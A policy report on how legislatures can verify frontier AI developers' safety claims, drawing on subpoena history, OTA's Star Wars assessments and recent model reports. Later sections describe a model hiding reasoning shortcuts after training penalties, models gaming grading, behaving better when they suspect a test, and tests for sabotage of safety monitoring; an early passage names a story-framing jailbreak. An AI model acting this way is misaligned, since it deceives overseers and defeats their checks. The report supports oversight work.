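Under existing law, US congressional committees can subpoena a private developer's records if the inquiry has a legitimate legislative purpose. That should not be hard to show with so many AI bills under consideration. If a witness refuses, the full House or Senate can refer the case for prosecution. The penalty includes up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 after defying a House committee. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

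Congress can also ask a court to order a company to produce the records. A Senate subcommittee did this with Backpage, a classified advertising website that claimed to screen out sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed the company's records in October 2015, its chief executive refused to comply, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 the following March to sue. A judge ordered him to comply in August 2016. The subcommittee's January 2017 report used internal documents to argue that Backpage had been publishing advertisements after deleting incriminating words from them.

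The case is encouraging because a committee obtained a technology company's records and found that they contradicted its public account. But it took 15 months and a unanimous vote against an unusually unsympathetic company. An AI company with a popular product would have more support in the Senate, and it might release several models before a similar case ended.

A committee also has to know what to ask for. A demand for "all documents about safety" invites a long legal fight, followed by a huge volume of documents. Technical staff could narrow the demand to the results of every run of a named test, including runs on versions the company never released. CRS or GAO could help draft such a request even without the power to enforce it.

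In Britain, the House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records." Committees usually invite witnesses and issue a formal summons only when an invitation fails. If the witness ignores the summons, the committee can report the matter to the House, which can declare the witness in contempt of Parliament. That threat is rather weak, because the Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee in 2018, the House admonished him, but a few months later he was the prime minister's adviser.

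The power also has little practical effect on someone who stays abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in San Francisco. POST cannot compel anyone, so a committee that wants to force an answer must use its own authority.

### The Facebook documents

The best-known British use of these powers against a technology company began with Six4Three, a small American app developer that was suing Facebook in California. Six4Three had obtained internal Facebook emails through the lawsuit, and the court had sealed them. At the time, in 2018, the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport was investigating disinformation and Facebook's handling of personal data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had repeatedly declined to give evidence in person.

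That November, Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business. The committee ordered him to hand over the documents and sent the Serjeant at Arms, the officer responsible for order in the Commons, to his hotel. When he didn't comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He copied the files for the committee, which published about 250 pages on 5 December, over Facebook's objections and despite the American court's seal.

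The emails were useful evidence of Facebook's intentions. The company had announced that it was restricting apps' access to data about users' friends, but the documents showed that it had made special arrangements for some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, and that managers had discussed the commercial value of access to data. In one exchange from 2013, Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, a rival's new video app, from a feature. Testing Facebook's software could not have revealed the reasons for that decision.

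Facebook replied that the documents were incomplete and misleading without context. It had an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit because Six4Three had gathered the material to win a lawsuit, and the committee could not make Facebook in California produce the surrounding messages.

The committee had also been lucky. It got Facebook's emails because an American court had already forced Facebook to disclose them and a litigant opposed to the company then brought copies to London, within Parliament's reach. A committee investigating an AI developer can't count on similar luck. It is more likely to obtain internal records regularly if a law requires the developer to create them and give them to someone.

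### Who receives developers' safety reports

Several governments now have such rules for frontier AI, though the information goes mainly to executive bodies.

| Rule | What developers provide | Who receives it | What legislators can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Reports of serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized annual reports from 2027; individual incident reports if officials pass them on |
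| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Reports of serious safety incidents | State officials, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | No routine access for the European Parliament |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Advanced models for national security vetting, voluntarily | The executive branch | No new right of access for Congress |

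California's SB 53 is the most useful of these laws to a legislature. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. These developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Legislative staff need no special powers to read the published framework.

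Companies send their more sensitive information, incident reports and internal risk summaries, to the emergency services office, and the law exempts these documents from public records requests. Beginning in 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual report of anonymized, combined information on incidents. Members will be able to use it to track whether incidents are becoming more common, but not to identify which company to summon. They will see an individual incident report only if the office or the state's attorney general chooses to send it after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

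SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Developers that do this must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years, which gives a committee something specific to subpoena.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Here too, companies report to state officials rather than directly to the legislature. The EU's AI Office has greater powers. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and, since August 2026, seek fines. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about this work, but neither they nor STOA, their technology assessment unit, has a right to inspect a developer's file.

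The American executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is weaker. It set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of advanced models. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies take part voluntarily and that the period for vetting before release was cut from a planned 90 days to 30 after pressure from industry. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, so its low opinion of the order is to be expected, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary program rather than answer difficult questions.

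Even so, the order may help Congress indirectly. When a developer gives its test results to a federal agency, the agency has records of them, and the U.S. Code gives GAO a right to agency records that doesn't depend on the developer's consent. GAO could therefore ask a federal testing body what a company submitted and whether the body checked it. It could not do the same with California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office, so a federal reporting requirement would be considerably more useful to Congress than an identical state one.

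### Trade secrets, leaks and classified material

Developers can reasonably object to politicians reading their files. A description of a training method could save a competitor months of work, and a court could not undo the disclosure. Incident reports may also explain how someone defeated a model's safeguards. GAO found that such attacks may require only a cleverly worded prompt, such as a request for a story about how someone builds a bomb after the model has refused to give instructions. If a leaked report contained a prompt that still worked, any reader could try it.

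GAO's confidentiality rules answer part of this concern. GAO must protect a record as strictly as the agency that supplied it, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff if they disclose it without permission. But under the U.S. Code, these rules don't authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects what members say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held that he could not be prosecuted for it. A developer's lawyer would probably also bring up the Facebook emails, which a parliamentary committee published despite a court's seal.

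Oil companies worried that rivals would learn where they had found oil, so in the energy law Congress prohibited GAO from disclosing geological information, except to a congressional committee, if disclosure would seriously harm the owner's competitive position. The committee may release the information only as the law and the rules of the committee and its chamber allow. An AI law could treat training methods and details of unfixed weaknesses in the same way. Its penalty for leaks would need better drafting, because the penalty for leaking geological data is set in the U.S. Code by reference to another section that is no longer in the Code.

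Another energy statute, the U.S. Code's *Comptroller General, powers and duties*, also combines court-enforceable subpoenas with protection for trade secrets. Congress has evidently thought officials could inspect a company's records without publishing them.

On balance, the trade-secret argument is strong against publication but much weaker against confidential inspection by a few auditors. Checking most safety claims requires the test results, the instructions the testers followed and the decisions managers took afterwards, not a copy of the model or the method used to train it. People also claim trade secrecy rather freely. The Revolving Door Project recounts that when Idaho used an automated system to cut some disabled people's Medicaid budgets, officials refused to explain the formula, saying it was a trade secret. A federal court made the state hand it over.

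Classified material is harder to deal with, because the government controls the secrecy and may want it for its own reasons. GAO can't sue an agency for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations and law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Neither may delegate that decision, and whoever makes it must explain it fully to Congress.

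Within those limits, GAO can work with classified information. For its 2026 review of AI purchases, it went through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Defense Department and chose four to examine. But if officials classify the results of vetting a commercial model, auditors with security clearances may be able to read them while the committee can't mention them in a public hearing. If the company kept describing its model as safe, a member who had read evidence to the contrary could not quote it publicly.

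## How the Office of Technology Assessment checked the Pentagon's claims about missile defence

In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used classified information to check the Pentagon's claims to Congress about a missile defense system that nobody had yet built. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into destroying Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. This research program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars." A year later Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, concluded that a robust defense could eventually work.

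The Pentagon was promising a missile defence system that would depend on an enormous amount of untried software, which put Congress in much the same position as a committee facing an AI developer today. OTA's two main studies of those promises, from 1984 and 1988, are probably the fullest case of a legislature's own staff checking such claims.

### Carter's 1984 paper

OTA expected members of Congress to ask about missile defense, so in 1983 it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee who later became defense secretary. He and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's security program, had clearances to attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. That October, Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

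In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) wrote that he had full access to classified information but could give an adequate account without using it. The physics was well known, and the designs were still too vague for secret details to matter.

The program's new idea was to attack missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is hot and easy to see then, and destroying it also destroys every warhead it carries. After the boost phase, the warheads separate and decoys can travel with them. The proposed weapons included lasers and particle beams, some of them on satellites.

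Carter started with the time available to hit a missile while its engines were burning. The American MX burned for three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for five. One of his best arguments against the Pentagon's idea came from studies done for the Defense Department, which had found that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried a 25 percent smaller payload. It would also burn out inside the atmosphere, which some of the beams couldn't penetrate.

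He also compared defending a few targets with defending all of them. Suppose ten warheads are heading for ten missile silos, one for each, and the United States needs only one silo to survive. One perfect interceptor is enough, because the defenders can choose which silo to save. To save ten cities, they need 100 interceptors, because all ten warheads might go to the same city and nobody knows in advance which one. If the Soviet Union doubles its warheads, the silo defense needs one more interceptor and the city defense needs another 100.

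This arithmetic applies to interceptors based near their targets, which can't protect a distant city, and not to weapons in orbit. Carter's other main argument, which covered both, was that the defense had to stop every kind of attack, because the attacker needed only one to work and could try several by modifying small parts of its missile force.

Weinberger had pointed out that eminent experts once dismissed the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. Carter answered such comparisons by arguing that the laws of nature stay the same while engineers work around them, whereas the Soviet Union would try to defeat whatever the engineers built. No one could rehearse a nuclear war, either. Air defense crews in the Second World War had improved from raid to raid, but the crew of a missile shield would have no chance to learn.

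Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation ..." He was prepared to call a defense near-perfect even if it let through about 100 megatons of explosive power. He left open the value of partial defenses, which he said depended on contested theories of nuclear deterrence. He also found that the program's goal was too unclear to measure progress against.

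### The case against the paper

Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas asked OTA to publish Carter's findings before a Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 25 April 1984. OTA sent the paper to its Board two days before the hearing, although members usually had such documents for at least three days before release. Pressler released it the next day. At the hearing, OTA's director, John Gibbons, read out large sections of it.

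Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Warner's Heritage Foundation paper of November 1984, which argued the case against OTA. OTA wasn't hiding the project, though the $29,700 cost of Carter's work looks suspicious because it was just within what the director could spend without the Board's approval. A Foreign Relations Committee letter of 20 March, attached to the CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984), mentioned that Carter's paper would soon appear.

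Warner based his charge of bias on Carter's links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the group. Warner also complained that commentators mistook one contractor's opinion for OTA's official judgment. This complaint was fair, and Gibbons had added to the confusion by reading so much of the paper to the senators.

The charge of leaking secrets was more serious. According to Warner, Sharfman gave a draft to an Army missile defense official, who returned it on 10 April and warned that it contained sensitive material under the jurisdiction of the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. OTA never asked the SDI office to clear the paper and apparently didn't consult the Energy Department. A Livermore scientist complained to a senator that the paper revealed ideas his colleagues had kept secret.

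If Warner's account is right, OTA was careless, whether or not any secret got out. Nobody settled that question in public. Several senators wanted the FBI to investigate, but the FBI said it needed a request from OTA's Board or one of the agencies concerned. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask, because it would have had to identify the secret passages and admit that its own procedures had been lax.

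The objections to the physics are the hardest to judge, because Warner doesn't describe a single error. He says only that three sets of critics documented the paper's shortcomings exhaustively: the Pentagon's Defense Technologies Study Team, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the scientists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz. Some of their corrections may well have been right. But a mistake about, for example, the power of a laser would not necessarily have weakened Carter's conclusion, because he based it mainly on countermeasures and had said explicitly that making the devices work was not the hardest part.

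### Why OTA refused to withdraw it

On 4 June William Taft, the deputy defense secretary, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions." Gibbons sent Carter's paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist whose work led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research. In telephone interviews, all three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA let it stand.

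Warner dismissed the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defense, but he gave evidence only about Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. There were better reasons to question the reviewers' independence. In the paper's introduction, Carter had thanked Kent for his help. Perry sat on OTA's own advisory council and was about to become its chairman, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1985). But the council also included James Fletcher, who had led the Pentagon's technical study of missile defense, and Warner reports that the council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with Carter's paper.

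Three telephone calls to reviewers whom OTA had picked could not establish that Carter's calculations were right, but they gave Gibbons reasonable grounds for refusing the criticized department's request to suppress the work. Warner himself suggested that OTA print an agency's comments at the back of any report that relied on the agency's information, as the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) already did. That was a better idea than withdrawal, because readers could then have compared the two sides' physics.

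The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, provided a more independent check. Its *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* explains that the society appointed a group to study lasers and particle beams because scientists disagreed so much about Reagan's proposal. The 18 physicists reached negative conclusions about some key components, according to *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, a 1987 article by Yoo in the Harvard student newspaper. Several of them accused Weinberger of holding up the report for political reasons.

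The refusal seems to have helped OTA's reputation in the long run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which argues for rebuilding the office, treats the refusal as the test of Gibbons's effort to earn both parties' trust. By 1988, an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player."

### The 1988 report

Despite the dispute, Congress used its fiscal year 1986 appropriations to order OTA to find out whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack. In the accompanying conference report, it also told OTA to examine the software. The study took almost two years. By then the SDI office had proposed a reasonably specific design, so OTA could assess it as well as general concepts.

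The first of the plan's three phases called for hundreds of satellites, each with about ten small rockets to hit rising missiles, and more than a thousand interceptors on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy this phase between 1995 and 2000. The system might then destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking Soviet warheads.

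The satellites themselves might not survive, because the Soviet Union could probably adapt existing missiles to attack them with nuclear explosions, and it might start while the United States was still putting them into orbit. SDI officials replied that they could protect the satellites. OTA also found that the officials and their contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defenses in space, in which case each might gain a great deal by shooting first.

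OTA's best-known finding concerned the system's software, which would have to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets within minutes. OTA saw a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary.

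OTA argued that large software systems become dependable through use. The long-distance telephone network became dependable only after engineers had spent years finding and fixing faults while it was in service. A missile defense would not get realistic use until a nuclear war, and that would probably be its only such use. Its design would also keep changing, and OTA thought the system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

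No existing system offered a good model either. Air traffic control and the Navy's AEGIS ship defense differed too much from a national shield, and the United States had written software only for defenses that intercept warheads near the end of their flight. Adding interception in mid-flight would probably make the software more complex than any that then existed. OTA also thought software engineering was advancing too slowly to solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

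SDI officials answered that they could manage the software and test it adequately. They pointed out that the military had deployed AEGIS and the Minuteman missile without testing either as a complete system. This was a fair reply to anyone who demanded perfect tests, but Minuteman had to fly to a target chosen in advance, while a missile defense would have to respond to an attack designed to confuse it.

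Newspapers exaggerated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported, based on the Washington Post, that the system would "likely" fail. OTA had given no such estimate, and had described a significant probability only as one large enough to take seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) rejected OTA's reasoning but acknowledged that the press had misread the report.

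The Heritage paper objected that critics imagined one giant program running the whole battle. Designers could instead divide the work among many small computers, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. In a new scheme called Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small satellites would each find and hit missiles largely on their own. A panel advising the Pentagon had estimated in 1985 that a defense with no coordination would need only about 20 percent more weapons. Engineers could test the computers with simulated attacks, since a computer would process simulated data the same way as data from a real attack.

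This addressed the problem of coordination well but the problem of first use less well, because thousands of satellites running the same program would share the same mistakes, and a simulation can include only the attacks its designers have thought of.

### The three missing chapters

OTA gave Congress a classified version of the report at the end of August 1987 but didn't publish a public version until May 1988, after negotiating with the Defense Department over what it could include. The SDI office helped revise the whole text, and both organizations agreed that the result contained no secrets. The department still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with how an enemy might get past the defense or destroy it.

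OTA printed the withheld chapters' tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions without the supporting analysis. In the preface, it complained that the decision to withhold them kept nothing from adversaries that they didn't already know and "stifles rational public debate." OTA had an interest in publishing its work, while the department wanted to build the system and was also deciding how much voters could read about its weaknesses. The department's position is hard to reconcile with Carter's paper, which had discussed countermeasures openly four years earlier.

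Members of Congress could read the classified version, so they still had the Office of Technology Assessment's check on the Pentagon's claims, but outside physicists could not test the reasoning in the classified chapters.

### What happened to the program

Neither study stopped SDI. Fletcher's team had drawn up a five-year, $25 billion plan for the research it considered necessary just to judge whether a defense was feasible, as one of its leaders recalls in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. By 1988 Congress had authorized only a fraction of that money. OTA's work gave skeptical members technical arguments for spending less, but there is no good evidence of how many votes it changed.

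In April 1988, as news of OTA's second study came out, Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, rejected it in a television interview. He was then considering a Pentagon panel's advice to replace the first phase with ground-based rockets that were cheaper but much less effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The panel favoured the rockets because they would be easier and quicker to deploy. Its advice shows that the department's own advisers had doubts about the space-based plan, though not that OTA had persuaded the Pentagon.

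OTA had a clearer influence on the wider debate. Lakoff and York (1989) said they had "all but plundered" three OTA studies, including Carter's, for *A Shield in Space?*, their critical history of SDI. York had been the Pentagon's first director of defense research. Both men thought the program was vulnerable mainly because Reagan had launched it without consulting the people whose support it would need, and they expected it to fade after he left office.

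It did fade, and the Pentagon never built the system that OTA assessed. Later missile defenses had smaller aims. *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) described the systems then receiving extra money from Congress as less ambitious than Star Wars. According to *Cold War Finale Made Missile Defense Possible* (2010), Carter, by then a senior Pentagon official, said the end of the Cold War had made effective missile defense possible. This is consistent with his 1984 judgment, which concerned a shield against the whole Soviet arsenal.

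Carter's judgment has therefore held up well. The software finding is harder to assess because nobody built the system to test it. Programming methods have also changed so much that any new project would need to reassess OTA's pessimism about them. The question has practical relevance again, since in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new national missile shield that would include interceptors in space.

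### Why OTA could do it

OTA could reach these conclusions without running the system because Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete," a claim that one cheap, working countermeasure would be enough to refute. Carter could find such countermeasures with known physics, and OTA could judge the software from the history of other large systems. A legislative committee can also check some claims about future AI models without running tests. If a company promises that a model will be dependable in a situation that nobody can safely rehearse, the committee can ask what evidence could support the promise. But nobody can calculate from physics how often a particular model will give dangerous advice, so checking that would take tests.

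Access mattered as well. Carter and Sharfman held higher clearances than any member's personal aides and all but a handful of committee staff, so few others working for Congress could have done the job. The weapons laboratories and several military agencies cooperated with Carter. For the 1988 report, contractors such as Boeing, Lockheed and TRW also made their staff available.

The law required agencies to give OTA information, but it worked less smoothly in practice. In the late summer of 1984, the CIA gave OTA's staff two secret two-hour briefings. But that November, an official wrote in an internal memo that the agency had no fixed rules for dealing with OTA, GAO or CRS and decided each request separately. The CIA's analysts weren't keen to spend more time on the subject.

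The CIA refused OTA's request for six of its publications. Sharfman cited the law, but the CIA's *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984) records advice that his citation did not oblige the agency to comply. Briggs (1984), in *Letter to Peter Sharfman from Charles A. Briggs*, politely declined to help further. Sharfman had been more successful in 1980, when he had the chairman of OTA's Board ask the CIA's director for special clearances. This suggests that a senior politician's request carried more weight than the statute.

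The 1988 report also had an advisory panel, which Carter's paper had lacked. The panel's 18 members included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had published a critique of SDI's software. The SDI office sent an observer, and one panel member later became the office's chief scientist. As on other OTA panels, members did not have to endorse the report. The panel probably made the report harder to dismiss as the work of one side. Warner's 1984 paper had dealt mostly with OTA's motives and procedures, whereas the Heritage Foundation's reply to the 1988 report concentrated on how to design the software.

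## What it takes to check a claim about a frontier AI model

Most of a frontier developer's claims are about how a particular model behaves or how the company built it. To check them, a legislative office needs access to the model, the company's records, or both. Some checks take a subscription and a few days, but others require information that even the British government's testers don't get.

### Kinds of claim and the access each one needs

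A benchmark score is usually the easiest claim to check. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and when the tasks and the model are both public, two engineers can rerun the test and compare their score with the company's. They need the same version of the model, the same settings and enough money to let the model work on each task for as long as it did in the company's test, because models usually score higher with more time. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model's hacking abilities look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If an office repeats a test on a tenth of the company's budget and gets a lower score, that doesn't show the company's claim was false.

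A score can also be accurate but misleading if the model's training data included the answers. Staff can look for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score drops, which takes subject experts and perhaps several weeks. To be certain, they would have to search the training data, which the developers GAO interviewed for its 2024 assessment would not describe in any detail.

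Checking safety test results requires more access. Staff can question the public product to check a claim that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, but this tests the model together with any filters the company has added. If the claim is about the model's own capabilities, the company has to supply a version without the filters. The office also needs secure storage for the answers and biologists to judge them.

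Companies also make claims about security, for example that nobody could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This claim concerns the company's computers, buildings and employees, so access to the model doesn't help to check it. Testers would need written permission to try to break in, and they would need to read the company's logs for signs that someone else has already broken in.

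Claims about training concern events inside the company months earlier, and the finished model is poor evidence of them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An outsider who had only the finished model would have seen cleaner reasoning and might well have concluded that the model had improved. Google could tell that the model was leaving more of its shortcuts unmentioned because it had the training records. Researchers at the UK institute don't receive information about how developers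 train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

If a company says that an unreleased model can't do some dangerous thing, nobody outside can check without using the model. If it says that the model can do something, it may be able to publish the result for others to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used its Claude Mythos Preview model in July 2026 to find an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard on digital signatures. HAWK's designers could examine the attack, and they withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Anthropic also said that the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, but those are claims about its own records, which outsiders can't confirm by examining the attack.

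The staffing and times in this table are rough estimates.

| Claim | Least access that could verify it | People and equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The public product, in the version and with the settings the company used | Two engineers and a budget for model use | Days to weeks |
| Safety test result | The model with and without filters; the test records | Four to six testers, subject experts, secure computers | One to three months |
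| Security | The company's systems, logs and security staff | Experienced security testers with written permission | Two to six months |
| Training practice | Training records, code and the engineers involved | Auditors and machine learning engineers working together | Several months |
| What an unreleased model can do | A published result that others can check, or the model itself | One or two specialists for a proof; a full test team for behavior | Days for a proof; months for behavior |

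### Google's claim about sabotage

Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Safety monitoring systems watch what a model does as it works, so that a person can step in. Google's claim matters partly because developers now use their models in AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the company was automating some components of this research, though people remained involved. A model that interfered with monitoring there could also affect the next model.

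An office with only Google's published documents would do well to start with the key assumptions stated in the safety report's assessment of loss of control (the risk that people can no longer correct or stop a model). Staff would then look for what Google counted as sabotage and how many times it ran the tests.

Testers can easily miss a rare behavior if they do too few runs. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs therefore has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a test of 100 runs. Testers need about 300 runs to get that chance below 5 percent, and about 30,000 if the fault appears once in 10,000 runs. A model with that rarer fault would still misbehave about 100 times a day if it did a million tasks a day and each gave it the same opportunity.

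The formula also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it depends on the runs being a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. A thousand runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how the model will behave in a different one.

How often a model misbehaves in testing depends partly on how the test is designed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that earlier Gemini models misbehaved in around 2 to 3 percent of simulated work scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8 percent with an automated auditor designed to press the models harder. If Argon did better than its predecessors, Google may have built a better-behaved model or used gentler tests. Staff could tell which only if Google had run the same tests on both generations, so they should check whether it did.

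Committees should also check who ran the tests. Google's safety report has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but its sections on loss-of-control thresholds and overall risk have no such heading. Outsiders may still have taken part in that work, and a committee could ask Google whether they did.

The office still couldn't tell from any of this whether the tests had happened as Google described. Google did admit that in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left out. That admission is some reason to trust the rest of the account, but a committee shouldn't rely on it heavily.

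With the test records, staff could check Google's numbers and read a random sample of transcripts to see whether they agreed with Google's grading. The sample need not be huge. If staff read 300 transcripts and found none in which Google had overlooked sabotage, they could be 95 percent confident that it had overlooked sabotage in no more than about 1 percent of all the transcripts. At half an hour per transcript, two people who each read all 300 would need about four weeks.

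The transcripts would also show how often the model wrote that it suspected a test. The earlier Gemini models sometimes recognized one correctly, and they usually behaved better when they did, though occasionally worse. Good behavior from a model that has noticed the test is therefore weak evidence about what it will do at other times. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, since Google's accident in training showed how much a model's written reasoning can leave out.

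The office would have to run its own tests to get evidence not shaped by Google. Staff would write new scenarios, keep them from the company until the tests were over, and decide for themselves what counted as sabotage. They would need the model connected to realistic files and tools, with its written reasoning visible, rather than just a chat window.

The UK institute has done work of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside a frontier developer and tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. One was a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The team also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use.

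If a legislature's staff saw sabotage in such a test, this would show that Google's finding does not hold in general, although Google might reply that the scenario was unrealistic. If they saw none, the committee would have a second clean result from people with no stake in the product, which is considerably better than one from Google. It still would not prove that the model will never interfere with monitoring, and the staff would have to repeat the test when Google changed the model.

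### Why outsiders could check the lattice results so quickly

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new encryption systems meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had produced the results. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A claim that AI has weakened the mathematics behind a national encryption standard could easily alarm a legislature, but outside experts and the US standards agency published their views of the claim within three days.

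Anthropic published machine-checked proofs that anyone with a suitable computer can check again. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the proofs are in Lean, a language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer program to check. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author is honest.

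The program can't judge whether a correct theorem matters, so people turned to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking the two US standards concerned, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach.

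The reason is the way the attack's running time grows. Both standards build their lattices from blocks of size *n*, and the number of blocks depends on the rank, *k*. Leaving out less important factors, the running time is *n* raised to the power of log *n* times a polynomial in *k*. If *k* is fixed, this grows much more slowly than an exponential in *n*, so the attack would be a serious problem for a system that got its strength from larger blocks. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by raising *k*, which increases the exponent. Even on assumptions that favor the attacker, CIRG estimated that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

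On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issues the standards, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in the standards' security, though it urged organizations to move to them faster (NIST 2026).

The checking took slightly longer than the dates suggest. Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and the NIST statement came 17 days after they were shared. The panel also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would require. Still, 17 days is much shorter than the year that GAO has allowed for a technology assessment. A legislative office with one good mathematician could have run the proof checker, read CIRG's assessment and briefed a committee the same week, without any access to the model.

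Claims about a model's behavior can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. A test covers only the cases somebody tried, while a theorem covers every case that fits its terms. A proof file contains everything needed to check it and doesn't change, but a model may answer differently when someone rephrases the request, gives it another tool or installs an update. A model may also behave better when it is being observed.

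One part of Anthropic's announcement did resemble Google's claim about sabotage. The company said it had found no improvement in attacks by non-quantum computers on any mainstream lattice system. No proof can show how hard someone searched before finding nothing. CIRG therefore asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A committee could ask for the same details about any safety test that found no problem.

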